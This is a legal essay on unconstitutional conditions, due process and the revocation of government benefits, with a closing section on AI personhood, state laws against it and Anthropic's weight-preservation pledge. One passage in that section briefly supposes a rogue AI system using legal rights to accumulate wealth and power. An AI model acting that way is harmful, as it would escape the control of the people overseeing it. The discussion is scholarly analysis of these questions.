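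Kathleen Sullivan argued that a ban on abortion counselling in federally funded clinics needed strict review, partly because patients who relied on those clinics would get one-sided information. The Supreme Court did not adopt her view when it upheld such a ban two years later in *Rust v. Sullivan* (the Sullivan in the case name is the federal health secretary).

### A policeman's politics

The doctrine's bluntness troubled both Holmes and Van Alstyne, and it matters most in public roles. Van Alstyne traced this bluntness to a "basic flaw", the assumption that a bargain and a command produce "the same result", in Sutherland's words from *Frost*. Holmes had made a similar point about speech generally, that forbidding a false shout of "Fire!" in a crowded theatre is not the same as forbidding it in a bedroom.

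A ban on political fundraising by policemen protects shopkeepers who might be afraid to refuse an officer, and it stops a mayor from using the force to pay for his campaign. Banning fundraising by the general public would serve neither purpose. Van Alstyne noted that the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, if applied literally, would ignore this difference. It would also mean that the Supreme Court was wrong in 1947 to uphold the federal law that keeps civil servants out of party politics.

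Van Alstyne's other example was the questioning of policemen about their work, and the Supreme Court took much the same view of it in *Gardner v. Broderick* (1968). New York could not dismiss a policeman for refusing to give up his immunity from prosecution, but it could have dismissed him for refusing to answer questions narrowly related to his duties, as long as he kept that immunity.

This objection defeats an absolute rule against conditions on rights, but it does not support the greater-includes-the-lesser argument, under which New Bedford needed no reason for Rule 31. Under Van Alstyne's argument, the city needed a good reason connected with police work, and that reason would not have justified a similar rule for a veteran claiming a tax exemption.

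### Should there be one doctrine at all?

In *Is There an Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine* (1989), Sunstein argued that the issues were too particular for a general rule. He wanted courts to look at the specific constitutional provision, ask whether the condition affects a protected interest in a troubling way, and then decide whether the government can justify the effect. In a 1990 article he went further and called the doctrine an anachronism. He thought it arose when judges saw private property and markets as the natural state of things and public spending as an intrusion, a view that no longer fits a government that spends and regulates everywhere.

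His approach describes the cases fairly well. The Fourth Amendment's wording helped New York in Barbara James's case. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to compel people to incriminate themselves, so pressure is central there in a way it isn't for speech. Courts take yet another approach to conditions on building permits and on grants to states.

But a judge who follows Sunstein still has to decide whether withholding $500 "abridges" the freedom of speech, which requires a baseline. Dropping the general doctrine only moves the problem into each clause, where judges may solve it differently. Epstein (1989), in *Unconstitutional Conditions and Bargaining Breakdown*, gave another reason to expect the doctrine to last. Courts presume in one area of law that the government may act, and in another that the individual is free. As long as both areas exist, some laws will fall into both, such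 as a spending programme that restricts speech. A general rule also has the modest use of stopping officials from ending the discussion by calling the benefit a privilege.

### Can consent enlarge the government's power?

All these writers accept that the holder's agreement matters at least sometimes. Hamburger (2012), in *Unconstitutional Conditions*, argued that it never matters once the government has reached a constitutional limit. He had earlier accepted the usual distinction between threats and purchases.

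He describes the federal government's authority as the powers the Constitution grants, minus the rights and structural limits it imposes. Within what remains, the government may offer all sorts of bargains, including some that achieve things it could not order. But the people as a whole set the limits by law, and one person cannot repeal a law by private agreement. A contract with a single citizen therefore cannot give the government a power that the Constitution denies it.

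Hamburger's view does not force anyone to use her rights. A woman may keep quiet about the governor all her life, but according to Hamburger she can't authorise the government to restrict her speech. If she takes $500 for promising five years' silence and then speaks in the fourth year, the state will go to court to hold her to the promise. Hamburger would count this as government force, even though she signed willingly.

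Hamburger's answer differs from the more familiar complaint that people don't agree freely. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue that American law has relied more heavily on consent over the past fifty years, while unequal bargaining power, poor information and predictable errors of judgment have given people more reason to doubt it. Better information or more bargaining power might ease that complaint but would not affect Hamburger's, which applies equally to a rich and well-advised holder.

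Hamburger's 2021 book, *Purchasing Submission*, extends the argument to government by inducement in general. In his review of the book, Kozel mentions federal money used to change states' drinking ages and expand their Medicaid programmes. In the 2012 article, Hamburger was especially concerned about charities and churches, which may not campaign for candidates if they want to keep their tax status. He suggested that if Congress was worried about tax-deductible political donations, it could deny the deduction for them and leave the organisations free to speak.

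His view seems to condemn too much. Law & Liberty's review of the book objects that private firms and governments often have good reason to limit what their employees say. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publishing it. The Court gave the government his profits from a book, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Hamburger would have to call that ruling wrong or explain why the limit did not apply. Another review, Anchoring Truths' *A Price Too Great*, argues that the book offers too few practical ways forward.

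Hamburger's theory does not entirely avoid the baseline problem either. Even if a court disregards consent, it still has to decide whether the government has restricted speech or merely declined to pay someone. In many cases he relies on force to answer this, which is easy to find in a lawsuit over a broken promise but harder to find when the state simply stops paying.

### Rights of the holder and limits on the grantor

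Some of these answers work only if the holder already has rights that the condition could take away. Kreimer's is the clearest example. Anyone can lose $500, but the loss becomes a constitutional penalty only if the state imposes it because the person used a right. Berman's account has the same requirement, and Epstein's mostly does too, since a monopolist can extract liberties only from someone who has them. Sullivan's concerns about even-handedness and caste compare one group of rights-holders with another.

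The dispute over HIV funding shows how much this can matter. The Supreme Court protected the American groups from the required policy but not their foreign affiliates, even though the grantor, the programme and the policy were the same. Only the recipients' status differed, and the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

Other reasons depend on what the grantor may do, regardless of who the holder is. Hamburger's theory is mainly of this kind, because he treats rights as limits on government as well as possessions of individuals. His best example is the ban on establishing a religion. The government can violate it just by paying a church, even if the church welcomes the money and nobody has lost any freedom. Limits on which branch of government may act work similarly. Sullivan's wish to keep part of life outside the state's control is also partly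 a reason of this kind, since a condition that silences one speaker affects everyone who would have listened.

Sunstein's approach separates clauses that protect a particular holder from clauses that restrict the government. The protection against self-incrimination belongs to a "person", while the First Amendment begins with what Congress may not do. That wording did not help the foreign affiliates, however, so even a clause addressed to the government can apply only when the claimant is someone it protects.

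A limit on the grantor also needs someone who can enforce it. In *Flast v. Cohen* (1968), the Supreme Court let federal taxpayers sue over public spending on religion, but it has kept this exception to the general bar on taxpayer suits narrow. If the holder has no rights and no one else can sue, no court can stop the government from exceeding its power.

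## What the government can still take back

Someone with constitutional rights and a good lawyer can still lose a benefit if whoever grants it changes the rules. Ephram Nestor lost his Social Security pension this way when Congress changed the rules.

### Nestor's pension

In 1954, Congress amended the Social Security Act by adding section 202(n), which ended payments to anyone deported on certain grounds, including past membership in the Communist Party. Nestor, who never became an American citizen, qualified for his pension in 1955. The government deported him for having belonged to the party, although membership had been legal at the time. According to the Cato Institute, he lost $55.60 a month. A federal trial court held that section 202(n) had taken an "accrued property right" from him.

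The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) by five votes to four. Justice John Harlan, writing for the majority, distinguished the pension from a private annuity, which is a contract under which the buyer's premiums pay for the benefits. A Social Security pension depends on the worker's earnings record and a formula set by Congress. The 1935 Act had also reserved to Congress the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of it, and Harlan thought that a programme meant to last for generations needed this power anyway. The Social Security Administration's *Other Legal Rulings* lists the case as the one that settled that paying the taxes does not create a contractual right to benefits.

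Harlan accepted that the Due Process Clause protected Nestor against arbitrary treatment, so he did not treat the pension as a mere privilege. But he would strike down a change only if it was "patently arbitrary" and had no rational justification. He found a justification in the fact that a deported man would not spend his pension in the United States. It did not matter to him whether Congress had actually reasoned this way, or whether the same reasoning applied to other pensioners living abroad. Almost any change can pass such a test, because the government's lawyers can supply the reason afterwards.

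The dissenters thought Congress was punishing Nestor, in breach of the Constitution's bans on bills of attainder and on laws that punish conduct retroactively. Justices Douglas and Brennan each wrote a dissent making this argument, and Chief Justice Earl Warren joined Brennan's. Black (1960), in *Flemming v. Nestor*, added that the government was depriving Nestor of a statutory right, and that no court would let a private insurer treat a paid-up policyholder this way. Nestor had paid contributions, which helps to explain why Black defended his pension but, ten years later, refused to treat welfare as property.

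Harlan answered that a court needs very clear proof before it calls the loss of a benefit a punishment. Even if Nestor had won on the dissenters' grounds, Congress could still have cut everyone's pension.

A government can bind itself more tightly by making a contract. During the First World War, the United States sold life insurance to soldiers, and in 1933 Congress tried to cancel some of the policies to save money. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the policies were contracts, and therefore property, and that Congress could not simply cancel them. Justice Louis Brandeis contrasted them with pensions, which he called gratuities that Congress could withdraw at any time. He also noted that Congress could withdraw its consent to be sued, in which case policyholders would keep their rights but could not enforce them in court.

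### A change for everyone

Section 202(n) affected a small and unpopular group. Most changes to benefits affect far more people, and the U.S. Supreme Court considered an ordinary change of this kind in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985). The food stamp program excluded 20 per cent of a household's earnings when calculating its benefit, and in 1981 Congress cut that share to 18 per cent. For a family earning $500 a month, this added $10 to its counted income. Because benefits fell by 30 cents for each counted dollar, the family lost about $3 a month.

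Massachusetts notified every food stamp household with earnings that its benefit might fall or stop, and that the household could ask for a hearing and keep the old amount until then. The state did not tell any household what its new benefit would be, and recipients argued that due process required it to do so.

Justice Stevens, writing for a six-to-three majority, disagreed. When Congress changes a benefit for everyone, the Court held, "the legislative process provides all the process that is due", and recipients had no more right to advance notice of a new law than other voters did. A government lawyer had argued to the Court that recipients had property in the benefit "specified by law at any particular time", so when the law changed, the property changed with it. He conceded that an official who reduces one family's benefit because of a disputed fact still owes that family a hearing.

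Brennan objected in dissent that the agency still had to recalculate each household's benefit, and that a family could hardly spot a mistake without seeing the figures. He seems right about the arithmetic, but his objection supports sending families a better letter and doesn't count against the cut itself.

The principle predates food stamps. In 1915 Holmes rejected a Denver landowner's demand for a hearing after Colorado raised the valuation of all the city's taxable property by 40 per cent. Holmes reasoned that a state cannot hear everyone affected by a general rule, and that people protect themselves through their power over those who make the rules. That reasoning was fair to Denver's taxpayers, but it would have been a poor answer to Nestor because he could not vote.

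### Benefits written without promises

Repealing a benefit requires a new law. A government can avoid needing one if it provides the benefit without promising it, and since *Roth* it has had good reason to word its grants carefully.

For years, courts searched prison rules for mandatory phrases that might give prisoners a right to a hearing. In *Sandin v. Conner* (1995), Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Court, said this discouraged states from writing clear rules at all, since a warden with unlimited discretion was safer from lawsuits. The Court told judges to look mainly at how severe and unusual the prisoner's loss was. It made no such change for jobs or welfare, where governments still have an incentive to give officials discretion instead of writing clear rules.

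Drafters can promise less by giving officials discretion, capping the budget, or setting an expiry date. Syfert's *Holman v. Block* illustrates the use of an expiry date with a 1987 federal appeals ruling on families who lost food stamps because they had not certified their income. The families had an entitlement only "of a limited nature", and no protected interest in receiving food stamps continuously.

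The most direct way for the government to keep its power to withdraw a benefit is to say in the law that no one is entitled to it. When Congress replaced Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) in 1996, it gave the states fixed grants, limited most families to five years of federally funded aid, and wrote that the law must not be read "to entitle any individual or family to assistance" under a state's programme.

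This did not settle the matter, because the states write the rules that decide who gets paid. Colorado's law disclaimed an entitlement too, but it also told counties to pay families who qualified and limited the grounds for sanctions. In *Weston v. Cassata* (2001), the Colorado Court of Appeals held that these families had a property interest despite the disclaimer, so the counties owed them proper notice before cutting their aid. In 1997, a federal appeals court had found no such interest in a separate programme, emergency shelter for homeless families in Washington, D.C., because there were fewer places than eligible families and the law left officials to choose among them. These two rulings suggest that real discretion protects a grantor better than a disclaimer does, though courts in other states need not follow Colorado's.

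A disclaimer does even less to protect an unconstitutional condition, because claimants can challenge the condition without showing that anyone promised them welfare. The 1996 law allowed states to limit new residents' benefits to what their old state would have paid. In *Saenz v. Roe* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down California's limit and held that Congress could not authorise such discrimination. Florida later required every TANF applicant to pass a drug test, and 108 of the 4,046 people tested were positive. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the testing was an unreasonable search, even though applicants had to sign a consent form.

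### Patents as public franchises

Courts have also applied privilege reasoning to holders who are not poor. Oil States owned a patent on equipment that protects wellheads during hydraulic fracturing, and in 2012 it sued a competitor, Greene's Energy, for infringement. Greene's asked the Patent Office to reconsider the patent under a procedure Congress had created in 2011. The trial judge interpreted the patent in Oil States' favour, but the Patent Office's board cancelled the disputed parts.

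In *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the Patent Office can cancel a patent it has issued, rejecting Oil States's argument that only a court could do so. Justice Clarence Thomas called a patent a "public franchise", a right that exists only because the government grants it. He compared it to permission to build a toll bridge, which Congress can grant while reserving the power to revoke it. Since the Patent Office had granted the patent, Congress could let it reconsider that decision.

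Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with Chief Justice Roberts, argued that for most of American history only courts could cancel an issued patent. He worried that an inventor's property would now depend on officials who answer to politicians.

Patents are still much harder to lose than a privilege in the old sense. The agency has to find that the invention did not meet a legal standard, such as novelty, and the owner can contest this before the agency and then appeal to a court. Thomas also warned against reading the decision to mean that patents are not property under the Due Process or Takings Clauses. But Oil States received no compensation, and the agency rather than a judge decided whether to cancel its patent. A year later, a federal appeals court held that cancelling a patent in this way is not a taking, even if the patent was issued before the procedure existed.

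### Visas and speech

State Department officials still use the old vocabulary, and in 2025 they repeatedly described a visa as a privilege and not a right. The statute gives them some support, because it lets the Secretary of State revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion" and allows almost no court review outside a deportation case.

Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, co-wrote an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. The government revoked her visa in March 2025, and masked agents arrested her on the street a few days later. She spent about six weeks in detention before a federal judge released her.

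The government argues that it may decide which foreigners stay, that courts are badly placed to judge foreign policy, and that Congress sent these disputes to the immigration courts. It can also cite a 1952 decision in which the Supreme Court let it deport lawful residents for past membership of the Communist Party. Its opponents, who don't claim a right to a visa, rely on a 1945 decision that recognised free speech for foreigners living in the country, and on the rule from *Perry* that the government may not act for certain reasons even where it needs no reason to act.

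Two academic associations sued over what they called a policy of deporting people for pro-Palestinian speech. In September 2025, after a trial, Judge William Young in Boston ruled for them. He held that foreigners lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens, and found that officials had meant to frighten others into silence. In January 2026 he limited the remedy to members of the two associations. If the government changed a qualifying member's immigration status, courts would presume retaliation unless the government proved it had a legitimate reason.

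The same month, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University protester who had permanent residence, not just a visa. It held, by two votes to one, that he had to take his claims through the immigration system before a federal appeals court could consider them, and it did not decide whether the First Amendment protected him. Also in January, an immigration judge ended the deportation case against Öztürk. By then the government's opponents had won on free speech in one court and lost on jurisdiction in another. The loss on jurisdiction matters a great deal to someone who may be detained until the right court hears him. Harvard faces a similar problem over its grants.

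### Federal jobs outside removal protection

On 3 June 2026 President Trump moved more than 8,000 career federal employees into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, where agencies can dismiss them at will. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar 2026) notes that the administration had at first promised to include about 50,000. Almost all the positions are at or above the top grade of the ordinary civil service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*. These employees can no longer appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal. Defense One (2026) reports that their whistleblower complaints now go to the employing agency's lawyers.

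The Office of Personnel Management's *Upholding Civil Service Protections and Merit System Principles* (2024) let employees who were moved between categories keep the protections they had earned, and appeal if an agency claimed they had lost them. The office, which runs federal personnel policy, withdrew those safeguards in February 2026, less than two years later.

In the Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service*, the government argues that supervisors find it very hard to remove people for misconduct or poor work. It also says that officials who influence policy should answer to elected leaders, and that their jobs will remain nonpartisan. This is a serious argument for some senior posts, because a president who cannot remove an official for obstructing a lawful policy can less fairly be held responsible for the results.

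A whistleblower group and an association of federal employees are suing in Washington over the change. The law exempts jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from its protections. The Government Accountability Project's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress used this phrase to mean political appointees. It also argues that the protections are vested property and that the government took them without notice or a hearing. The personnel office had announced that it would not provide "individualized due process". It had also drafted a form on which employees acknowledge, as a condition of keeping their jobs, that they have no right of appeal.

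Under *Roth* and *Loudermill*, a job that the government can end only for cause is property. But *Atkins* suggests that a legislature can remove the protection itself, and in 1997 a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to a Nevada employee whose job the legislature had reclassified. Here the President made the change, not Congress. He did so after agencies had examined what particular jobs involved, and a hearing might have shown that they had misdescribed some of them. The government can reply that it classified positions, not people. The employees' due process claim looks stronger than the Nevada employee's, but a court may never reach it, because if the exemption covers only political appointees, the President exceeded his authority and the employees win on that ground.

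The government has asked Judge Paul Friedman to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. He had not ruled on the merits by the end of October 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*, and a parallel suit in Maryland was no further along. Another obstacle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*, is that the statute governing agency rules does not apply to the President. The administration may have avoided some of the statute's requirements by having the President move the jobs himself.

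The administration has also dismissed career employees by relying directly on the President's constitutional powers under Article II. Judge Jesse Furman rejected that argument in October, in former prosecutor Maurene Comey's case. *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law* (Wagner, 2026) reports that he thought accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system. A full federal appeals court agreed in June to hear another such case, and on 4 December *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reported that a third could go ahead. These cases may matter more than the new category, because if the government wins them, Congress could not give such employees secure jobs, however clearly it promised them.

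### Did the distinction come back?

Rodney Smolla, a law professor, argued in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1982 that the right-privilege distinction had re-emerged. His title responded to Van Alstyne's, which had announced the distinction's demise fourteen years earlier. Judges no longer rejected claims by calling a benefit a privilege, but in Smolla's account they reached much the same result by defining "property" and "liberty" so narrowly that many losses raised no question of what process was due.

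There was plenty of evidence for this by 1982. Bishop had lost his police job without a hearing because a judge read an ambiguous ordinance against him. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), Louisville police had sent shopkeepers a flyer naming a man as an active shoplifter, though no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone deprived him of neither liberty nor property. In 1981 it ruled against a prisoner whose life sentence a Connecticut board had refused to shorten, without explanation. The board had shortened about three-quarters of the life sentences it was asked to review, but the Court held that the prisoner had only a hope of release and so no right to reasons.

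The thesis explains the drafting of the 1996 welfare law very well, and Schedule Policy/Career almost as well, since both are meant to remove the entitlement so that the government does not have to provide a hearing. *Weston* is a modest counterexample from a single state.

It explains the other cases less well. Harlan agreed that the Constitution protected Nestor's interest, and the Court in *Atkins* did not need to deny that food stamps were property. Nestor and the food stamp recipients lost because Congress kept the power to change their benefits, and a broader definition of property would not have helped them unless it also limited that power. Oil States lost an argument about which body could cancel its patent. Khalil's appeal failed over which court he had to use and when, before anyone decided how much legal protection his residence gave him.

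The distinction did not return for conditions on speech either. Applicants for federal jobs have no entitlement to them, and the government asked applicants to write an essay on how they would advance one of President Trump's executive orders. AFGE (2026), the largest federal employees' union, reports that a judge blocked the question nationwide in September because it probably violated the First Amendment. The government replaced the question and told agencies to ignore the answers already collected. The applicants would have lost under the reasoning that later courts took from *McAuliffe*.

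## Do these rules reach an AI system?

The federal job applicants could challenge the essay question because they were people, the question burdened their freedom of speech, and the government was asking it. An AI system whose legal standing depended on its conduct would have to meet the same requirements before the rules on hearings and conditions could help it. Today it would almost certainly not count as a person or have a constitutional right that could be burdened, and whether it met the third requirement would depend on whether the government had granted the standing.

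### Who counts as a "person"

The Due Process Clauses protect any "person" but do not define the word. Courts treat corporations as persons. Quartz traces the idea to *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), although the Supreme Court did not decide the question in that case. The court reporter, a former railroad executive, included in his published notes the chief justice's remark that the Fourteenth Amendment protects corporations, and later courts built on that remark.

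A corporation can demand due process before the government takes its property, but it does not have every right that a human has. For example, it cannot withhold its records because they would incriminate it. By contrast, the Supreme Court held in 1966 that a state is not a "person" under the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause, even though states own land, sign contracts and sue. A legislature that let AI systems own property would therefore not necessarily make them persons under the Constitution.

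Courts often justify corporate rights by pointing to the people behind the corporation. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court protected corporate political spending because corporations are "associations of citizens". This reasoning does not easily apply to an AI system, because its developer and users are not its members and already have rights in their own names.

An advocate for an AI system could instead argue from the system's abilities, but that argument has failed so far. Lawyers tried it for Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo, when they asked New York's courts to recognise her as a legal person and move her to a sanctuary. The state's highest court refused in 2022 by five votes to two. The dissenters would have let any autonomous being challenge an unjust loss of freedom, whatever its species.

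Courts have also refused to accept an AI system as an inventor or an author. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the Patent Act requires inventors to be natural persons, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a similar copyright case. The courts were interpreting statutes, which Congress could change, so their rulings don't settle what "person" means in the Constitution.

### Persons the state creates and persons it recognises

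If the law did make some AI systems persons, their security would depend heavily on which kind of person they became. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) separate fictional persons, which the law creates, from natural persons, which it only recognises. A corporation is a fictional person, so the state can give it whatever rights suit public policy and later remove them. "What the law brings into being by decree, it can take away," they write. A human being is a natural person even before anyone registers her birth. If a government refuses to recognise her, it wrongs her but does not end her personhood.

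Alexander and colleagues argue that a state could not make an AI system a fictional person first and a non-fictional one later, because the two kinds of rights have different sources. They also argue that when a legislature gives a river legal personality, the legal person is an organisation of humans who act for the river. On that view, a fictional "AI person" would be an organisation set up around the system, and the system would still be an object.

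In Hohfeld's terms, the state keeps a power over fictional persons to which natural persons are immune. A status that an AI system could lose through bad conduct therefore fits fictional personhood much better than natural personhood.

A state that charters a corporation does not automatically keep the power to change the charter. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), New Hampshire tried to take control of a private college by rewriting its charter, and the Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract the state could not rewrite. States responded by reserving a right to amend or repeal the charters they granted later, much as Congress did with Social Security in 1935. A legislature that created AI persons would be wise to include the same reservation, and anyone relying on the grant should check for it.

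Natural personhood may be less secure for a machine than for a human. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) suggest criteria that a state might require an AI system to meet before recognising it as a natural person. These include reasoning, autonomy, an identity that lasts over time, a robust inclination to act morally, the ability to keep promises and perhaps consciousness. Alexander and Simon do not think today's language models qualify.

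The last two criteria make conduct relevant again. A human who breaks every promise is still a person, but if an AI system did the same, a government that regretted recognising it could say that it had never met the criteria. The Patent Office cancelled parts of Oil States' patent in a similar way, by finding that the invention had failed a legal standard all along. Alexander and Simon would answer that states have no discretion to withdraw recognition from a known person. But somebody has to decide whether the system was a person in the first place, and reopening that decision could have the same effect as revoking recognition.

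### State laws against AI personhood

Some state legislatures have tried to settle the question in advance by denying AI legal personhood. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, and North Dakota and Utah followed in 2023 and 2024. Tennessee's bill was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, but by September AI Frontiers counted it among four enacted laws. Legislators have introduced such bills in 12 states since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026.

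The early laws were mostly not about AI. Idaho's sponsors were reacting to campaigns for the rights of nature and of animals, and their law covers environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects as well as AI. Utah added land, plants, weather and atmospheric gases. Kalantry (2025) points out in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* that both states had to accommodate corporations. Idaho did this by exempting legal entities it had recognised before 1 July 2022.

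Newer bills deal with AI directly. Those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from actions such as marrying, owning property or holding corporate office.

Many sponsors give religious reasons. Tammy Nichols, who introduced Idaho's bill, told Kalantry that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator, "not algorithms". She also thought AI personhood would undermine individual accountability and confuse contract law.

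Kalantry finds it inconsistent to reserve personhood for genetic humans while keeping it for corporations, but she agrees with the legislators that AI systems should not be persons. She has a better reason than they do, because she is concerned about liability. Corporate personhood shields the people behind a company. If an AI system were a person, someone it injured might be able to sue only the system, which would own only what its developer had given it. A legislature could require the developer to fund or insure the system, but nobody yet knows how much harm that would have to cover. California has instead barred defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

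This is a strong argument against letting developers use their systems to avoid liability. It is a much weaker argument against limited standing, since a legislature could promise an AI system a hearing before deletion and still hold its developer liable for everything the system did. Similarly, the worry that a company could create huge numbers of digital voters by copying a system is a reason to refuse AI systems the vote, but a much weaker reason to refuse them limited standing. AI Frontiers recommends narrow bans, like one on voting, in place of the general ones.

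The AI Frontiers article also argues that personhood might make advanced AI agents easier to control. An agent with its own goals needs money or computing power to pursue them. If it can own these resources, a court can take them away when it breaks the law. The article concedes that nobody knows how well this would work. Legal rights could also help a rogue system accumulate wealth and power.

Another objection is that the laws never expire. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. The article suggests that a ban should lapse after ten years unless the legislature renews it. It overstates the problem by calling the existing laws permanent, because a legislature can repeal them at any time. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI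 persons without the legislature's approval.

A state also cannot decide who is a "person" under the federal Constitution. Its law can still matter, because under *Roth*, property interests come from sources such as state law. If Idaho law denies AI systems the capacity to hold rights, it can hardly give them an entitlement for the Due Process Clause to protect. Congress could create a federal entitlement instead. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

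The four laws do not address whether an AI system can run a corporation. If an AI system did run one, the corporation would be the legal person, and its directors or owners could still replace the system without a hearing.

### A holder with no right to give up

Even if a court let an AI system sue to challenge a condition, the system would need a constitutional right that the condition burdened. A claimant can lose on that point alone, as the American health groups that won the 2013 ruling on HIV funding did when they returned to the Supreme Court in 2020.

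After the first ruling, the government still required the groups' foreign affiliates to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. American charities often work abroad through organisations incorporated in the host country, which may share the charity's name, logo and mission. The groups argued that they could not stay neutral while an affiliate with the same name had to take a side. A trial judge and a divided appeals court agreed.

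In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three, with Justice Elena Kagan taking no part. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned for the majority that foreign citizens outside American territory and foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the U.S. Constitution, and that separately incorporated organisations are separate legal units, each with its own rights and duties. The foreign affiliates therefore had no First Amendment rights of their own and could not claim those of the American organisations.

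The groups had argued that the public would attribute the affiliates' statements to them. Kavanaugh replied that the government had not forced the groups to affiliate with anyone, and that they could publicly explain where they disagreed. He also worried about foreign aid, which often comes with conditions on what recipients stand for. If foreign recipients had First Amendment rights, they could challenge those conditions in American courts. Without those rights, they could accept the terms or do without the money. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed and added that the 2013 ruling had been wrong.

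Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, thought the majority had answered the wrong question. He thought the case was about the American organisations' own speech, because people will take two organisations with the same name and logo for a single speaker. He seems right about how the public would see them. But his argument protects the foreign affiliates only because of their link to an American organisation. He doubted that foreigners abroad can never have constitutional rights, but his argument did not depend on the affiliates having any.

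An AI system would be in a similar position to the affiliates. It would be plainly unconstitutional for the government to give a human a protected standing on condition that they never criticised the government. If an AI system has no First Amendment rights, the same condition would not burden any right. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect that courts will not treat a language model as a separate entity with speech rights of its own, though they think the First Amendment probably protects what people create with one.

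The parallel is imperfect because the affiliates lost on the basis of their location rather than the kind of entity they were. Kavanaugh accepted that foreigners inside the United States can have constitutional rights, and foreign companies can sometimes have them too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an August 2026 appeals ruling in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. The appeals court held that the listing had deprived Hesai of a liberty interest protected by due process. An AI system running in a Virginia data centre is not abroad, so the 2020 ruling would not decide its case. A court would need another reason to refuse it rights, such as that it is not a person.

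In other ways the affiliates were better placed than an AI system, because they were legal persons that could sign or refuse a grant agreement and own property. It is hard to say that an AI system has chosen to accept a condition if its developer controls its training and decides whether it runs.

The 2020 ruling also creates a risk for anyone who wants to protect AI systems by making them separate legal persons. Currently, a developer or user can object that a restriction on a model's output restricts their own speech. If a legislature made the model a separate person, the government could answer, as it did in 2020, that separate persons have separate rights. The model's output might then have less protection than before, unless the new person had First Amendment rights too.

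A theory like Hamburger's, which starts from what the government may do, would avoid some of these difficulties, but someone with standing would still have to sue.

### A company's promise to its models

The most concrete promise to AI systems so far came from a private company. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly internally. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and preserving them makes it possible to run the model again. Anthropic also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences.

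Alexander and Simon note that the company gave the models' possible welfare as a reason for its commitment. They treat the commitment as evidence that a reversible off-switch, which stops a dangerous system without destroying it, is practical. In their view, suspending an AI person restricts its liberty, while deleting it would end its existence and need a far stronger justification.

The promise is generous in that a model does not have to behave well to benefit, but it is also narrow. Anthropic promised to store the weights but not to keep the models running, so it could switch a model off permanently without breaking the promise. The promise also gives no protection if the company fails and its creditors sell or delete the weights.

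Probably no one could enforce Anthropic's commitment to store its old models. Anthropic made the commitment publicly without naming anyone to whom it owed the duty. A contract normally requires a bargain between parties who can hold rights, and a model cannot hold rights. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a bargain if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. A customer who had built a product around an old model might try this argument, but storing the model would not give the customer access to it. A regulator could perhaps act if Anthropic had misled consumers, and shareholders might also have complaints, but both would be protecting people rather than the models.

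The constitutional limits on revocation don't protect an AI system from Anthropic either, because Anthropic is not a government. They would matter if the government ordered Anthropic to delete the system's weights, and Anthropic could then object as the owner of the weights.

A company that wanted to bind itself more firmly could sign a contract giving an outside archive a copy of the weights and the right to sue. American states already let an owner leave money in trust for a pet's care and name a person to enforce the trust, although the pet has no rights in court. A similar arrangement would protect a model better than Anthropic's announcement does, and no one would have to decide whether the model was a person.

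### Where conditions on AI fall now

Lawmakers who want to attach conditions to an AI system must currently address them to its developers and users. These are people and companies with constitutional rights, so the older cases apply to them directly. Under a licensing scheme, for example, the company that built the model would hold the licence. Mark and Scher advise regulators to spell out what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when it begins, which is the drafting problem that *Roth* created for every grantor.

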